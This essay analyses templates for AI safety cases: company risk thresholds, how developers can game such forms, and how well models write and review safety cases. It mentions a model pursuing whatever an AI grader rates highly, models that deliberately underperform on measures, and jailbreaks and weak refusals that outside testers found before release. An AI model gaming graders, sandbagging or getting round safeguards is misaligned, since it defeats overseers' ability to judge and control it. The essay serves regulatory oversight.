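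The companies have also gathered different kinds of evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Anthropic ran trials with novices, tested how well the model could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and used a public benchmark. OpenAI based its rating of an earlier model, o1-preview, on the model's ability to help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. Reed and colleagues scored the three companies' spring 2025 reports and found that the reports also left out different details of the tests.

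All three policies include conditions for halting a release, but the decisions are difficult to compare because each company judges for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's thresholds trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI won't release a model above its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

### Which differences a template could remove

Some of the differences between company policies are mostly in the labels. Microsoft rates a model "Critical", its top level, if the model lets a person with no scientific training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI rates the same ability at least "High", but reserves "Critical" for abilities such as helping an expert create a dangerous new threat. A regulator could reduce confusion by giving each level a standard name.

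A template could also require companies to state the attacker's skill and budget, the baseline, and which steps of the attack they tested. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI are similar enough that a single baseline could probably replace both. A shared list of weapons would show that OpenAI's threshold omits nuclear and radiological weapons, and OpenAI could then add them or explain why it omits them.

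Other differences are real disagreements, and a template could remove them only by picking a winner:

| Disagreement | One view | Another view |
|---|---|---|
| Does help count if other models already offer it? | OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so it counts. | Meta asks what its model would "uniquely enable", so it might not. |
| Should thresholds be numbers? | xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. | Microsoft prefers descriptions, because the science is young and it wants flexibility. |
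| What does a threshold measure? | Anthropic and OpenAI look at what the model can help someone do. | Google DeepMind looks at the extra harm it expects. |

The disagreement about other models matters more as AI improves. If five companies' models can all help a novice make the same weapon, each company could argue under a test like Meta's that its own model adds little, and no company would be responsible for the total risk. With a fixed 2021 baseline, all five models would cross the threshold, but a company might then have to withhold a model even if doing so made nobody safer. Reasonable people could choose either baseline, so a regulator that put one in a template would be making a policy decision and should acknowledge it.

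Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, wants to standardise at a lower level. Standards bodies would agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Companies would refer to that list in their frameworks and commit to writing safety cases at set stages of development. If a safety case was unconvincing, the company would revise its framework. Developers would still write their own arguments, but reviewers could check each model for the same capabilities. This won't work for every danger, because someone has to identify the precursory capabilities first, and a model might be able to cause the harm without any of them.

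The EU also considered a common scale. Pistillo quotes the second draft of the Code, which would have had companies define their risk tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final measure has no such wording. Each company must make its own tiers measurable, but they need not match other companies' tiers. The AI Office may therefore receive two careful reports on biological weapons and still have to work out whether one company's second tier is above or below the other's third.

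## Can a template be designed to resist form-filling?

Companies gave vague answers on the EU's training-data form even though its questions were mostly factual. A safety-argument template would have harder questions, and a developer that only wants to get through it could do so in several ways.

### How developers can game a template

The easiest way to fill in a template is to write text that would fit any system. "We tested the model extensively with internal and external experts" is probably true of every frontier model, so a reviewer learns nothing about this one from it. Readers learn to skip such text. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card for those models, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many things have to be in the card in case something goes wrong but look exactly as expected, and tries to skip them. This is a sensible way to read a long document, but a wrong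 entry can also look as expected, as the "Tolerable" rating in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case did.

A developer can also choose evidence that passes. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time. It will fail every attempt in about 11% of ten-attempt batches (0.8¹⁰), so a developer that runs five batches has a 43% chance of getting at least one with no successes. If the template has a blank for a test result but none for other tests, the developer can truthfully report only that batch.

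A blank labelled "hallucination rate" can be filled with different figures even when nobody is cheating, and the choice matters. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed five of the scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement on the day it launched the model. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2%. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's advantage grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the available model performs, and that may well be true.

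Finally, a developer can fill in the blanks after it has decided to release the model. Hawkins argues that a safety case written this late can't influence the design, and that the pressure to show the system is safe makes confirmation bias worse. Some developers already set capability thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. A template could go further and help expose late safety cases by requiring the dates when the developer set each pass mark and first saw the results.

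### When a language model fills in the form

A detailed, specific entry used to show at least that somebody had spent time on it, but a language model can now write one in seconds. This weakens Wassyng and colleagues' suggested remedy for mindless compliance, which was to make developers explain in writing why their evidence is good enough.

A template also makes the form easier for the model to fill in, because the printed text and acceptance criteria describe a good answer. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's opinion, but if a regulator used AI to screen safety cases, developers would have a strong reason to use a model with that ability.

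Fluent text can still contain mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those tasks are not safety cases, and models are improving quickly, but even a low error rate would matter in a long document. If a model got 98% of entries right, a safety case with 200 entries would contain about four wrong ones, all as well written as the rest.

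Researchers who measure such error rates should count invented test reports separately from real reports that don't support the claims above them. A reviewer can find an invented report by asking to see it. The second error is harder to notice because every document exists and every reference is correct.

Machine-written entries could also be better than human ones in some respects. A model with access to a firm's records can check that a static analysis report covers the right release of a pump's software, a check that a tired engineer might forget. The "builder" that Lee and colleagues propose should also keep the facts current. But the firm could then end up with an accurate safety case that none of its engineers had thought about. A regulator can't discover that by reading the document, so it would have to question the engineers.

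### Can a model do the reviewing?

If developers can produce entries this easily, regulators will be tempted to have models review them. No one has shown that models are good at this, and the results of the closest test are discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. The models had to identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

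The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing, and no other model was clearly better than guessing. A larger test could detect smaller differences. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores.

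The human figure also warrants caution because it applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear-cut. Across all initial judgements about proposals for the same question, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it did raise it to 68% where a researcher ended up strongly confident. The researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal before discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

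The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this had driven 42% of their predictions, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. If models review safety cases in the same way, they will favour entries that neatly answer the template's questions, which is what a form-filler provides. A regulator could try hiding the heading and asking the model what the entry proves by itself.

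Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A regulator that used a model to compare two developers' safety cases would have to run each comparison in both orders.

Research proposals differ from safety cases, and a model with poor taste in research might still be good at finding missing test results or contradictory claims. It would be reasonable to use models for those checks and have people judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

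### One blank in two versions

An acceptance criterion is the most direct defence against weak entries. For example, a developer might have to show that its model can't carry out a dangerous task, with 2% as an illustrative limit.

| | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | Tests show that [model] cannot carry out [task]. | In [number] attempts at [tasks], [model and version] succeeded [number] times. |
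| Acceptance criterion | None | The 95% upper bound on the success rate is below 2%. The developer chose the tasks and the number of attempts before testing, and reports every attempt. |
| "No successes in 10 attempts" | Fits the blank | Fails, because the upper bound is about 26% |
| "No successes in 300 attempts" | Fits the blank | Passes, because the upper bound is about 1% |

The upper bound comes from asking how capable the model could be and still fail every time. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

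(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 attempts, p is about 0.26, so a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would fail all 10 in about one batch out of 20. For 300 attempts, p is about 0.01. To meet the 2% limit, the developer needs at least 149 attempts if none succeed, or 236 if one does.

A reviewer can therefore reject the first entry with simple arithmetic. But the calculation also assumes that the attempts are representative of what an attacker would try. If the developer picked tasks that its model is bad at, the formula still gives 1%, and the entry passes. Choosing the tasks before testing doesn't prevent this, because the developer may already know the model's weaknesses.

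Independence can fail less obviously. Suppose the 300 attempts were 100 at each of three tasks. They are good evidence about those tasks. But if the claim is about the share of all dangerous tasks the model can do, the developer has sampled only three, and the upper bound on that share is 63%.

The limit may also be too high. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who can try 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Setting the limit therefore requires a judgment about how many attempts an attacker could realistically make, and the blank has no space for that reasoning.

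The same caution applies to tests of whether a model misbehaves. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which of the tests it had built after training the model. Knowing this helps a reviewer, because a model may do well on tests that resemble its training and badly elsewhere. A template could require this information from the start.

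### When the common measure is easy to game

Even a strict criterion is only as good as the measure it uses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits that they would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). In the post, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki also wants companies to agree on how to red-team the safety cases for such models. A regulator who wants a single number for a template might well choose perplexity.

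On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as a limit, including that it is easy to game. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), his point is that a company could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model gets no weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Developers would have at least as strong an incentive to do this in a safety case, where a poor score would support an inability argument.

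Kaplan's other objections would apply even if every company were honest. Loss does not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first, even though it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

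Ivanov roughly estimates the size of the first of these problems in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity has been rising about 52% as fast as the best models' ability overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, a pass mark based on perplexity would let through steadily more capable models even if no one cheated.

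Davidmanheim adds that the companies' numbers aren't directly comparable. Perplexity is usually calculated from a model's average loss per token (typically a word or part of a word), and Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8. A template could fix this by asking for loss per character on the same text, but only if its writers knew about the problem.

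Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures together are harder to game than one, as with China's paired tests of refusals. But a model could deliberately underperform on some of these measures too.

### Asking for the case against

A required counter-argument might reveal that the developer had chosen the wrong tasks, which no numerical criterion would do. Hawkins's method includes pauses in which the writers look for such challenges. Some challenges are evidence that a claim is false, such as a record, in the worked blank, of the model succeeding at a similar task. Others dispute the link between the claim and its support, such as an objection in the same blank that the tasks don't resemble real attacks.

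Hawkins tries this on the infusion pump, whose hazard log lists three hazards. The writers ask whether the design document matches the pump the factory makes, whether users might modify it, whether hospitals will use it as the guide says, and whether the log is complete. They then find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the log, and add it.

The writers have to deal with each challenge in one or more of five ways: rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence, covering it in the argument about how people will operate the pump, or monitoring for it. For example, they rebut the worry about modifications with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins recommends keeping the challenges and answers in the document so readers can see which doubts the writers considered.

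This is the best-developed safeguard against confirmation bias, but the pump is a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often real writers would find the missing hazard. A firm can also fill in a box for counter-arguments badly. In an example meant only to explain the notation, Hawkins draws a small argument that a structured brainstorm has identified every threat. A challenger says that a structured brainstorm isn't a good approach, the writers answer that standards recommend it, and the diagram marks the challenge as defeated. That is the sort of answer a form-filler would give, because it doesn't address whether this particular brainstorm missed anything.

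Language models make form-filling easier, since they can write a plausible objection and rebuttal together. A template could include a field for what the developer changed in response to each objection, with the dated engineering record of the change. Not every good objection leads to a change, but if a developer lists 20 and none of them changed the system, the tests or the argument, a reviewer should be suspicious.

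### Reviewers who try to prove it wrong

An outsider who tries to refute the safety case has less reason to go easy on it. Some recent evidence suggests that this works. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before release. SecureBio tested some versions with the separate filters that block dangerous biological requests switched off.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. With all the safeguards on, the model refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have got help. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. A template that asked only about the finished product would not have revealed that one of the two layers of protection had been weak.

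The new version refused every request on the test that had exposed the problem, but a developer could achieve that with a narrow fix. A reviewer should withhold some questions from the developer and use them to test the repaired version.

Testers need access at the right time as much as they need skill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that gets round its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. A template could record whether the last independent test covered the version the developer is releasing, and the regulator could reject the case if it did not.

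### A name, an expiry date and a right to depart

A template could also require a named person to answer for the argument. The Ministry of Defence did this after the Nimrod accident, but it made so many other reforms that nobody can isolate the effect. A senior person whose career depends on the claim has a reason to question the engineers before signing, but also a reason to add defensive text so they can say later that the document mentioned everything. A regulator could discourage this by limiting the document's length and asking the named person to explain the main steps in an interview without consulting the document.

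An expiry date would deal with arguments that were sound when written but no longer are. AI developers would need short expiry periods, because expectations about AI go out of date quickly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar game-like environments, its makers expected that even successful AI systems would need many more actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra has since surpassed people on the test's measure of efficiency. A safety case that relied on that gap would now be wrong. If renewal only meant changing the date, a language model could do it, so the developer should have to repeat the most important tests and list what has changed.

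The right to depart from the template, with reasons, helps honest developers whose systems don't fit it. Without this right, they would have to force their arguments into the blanks, and the regulator itself would be causing a kind of form-filling. Hawkins's method likewise lets a valid challenge change the argument's structure. The right is easier to abuse now that writing a fluent reason takes almost no effort, so reviewers should test the replacement argument as strictly as the one it replaces.

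### Do regulators have enough people?

Nearly all these safeguards depend on a capable reviewer reading the result. Counter-arguments, interviews and repeated tests also take up reviewers' time, while language models let developers submit more material with little effort. If a safety case has 50 important claims and each takes two hours to challenge, one reviewer needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The AI Security Institute has the technical skill, but its experience with GPT-5.5 shows that even a well-qualified body can lack what it needs to check a final version. A new regulator would probably start with less expertise and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

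A regulator with fewer reviewers can check some claims thoroughly without telling the developer in advance which ones. Suppose 5 of the 50 claims are badly supported. A reviewer who picks 10 at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of them, and needs 20 hours instead of the 100 it would take to check all 50. Random checks should also make developers more careful about routine entries. But if only one claim is badly supported, the chance of finding it falls to 20%, so the reviewer should always check the claims whose failure would do the most harm and use random checks for the rest.
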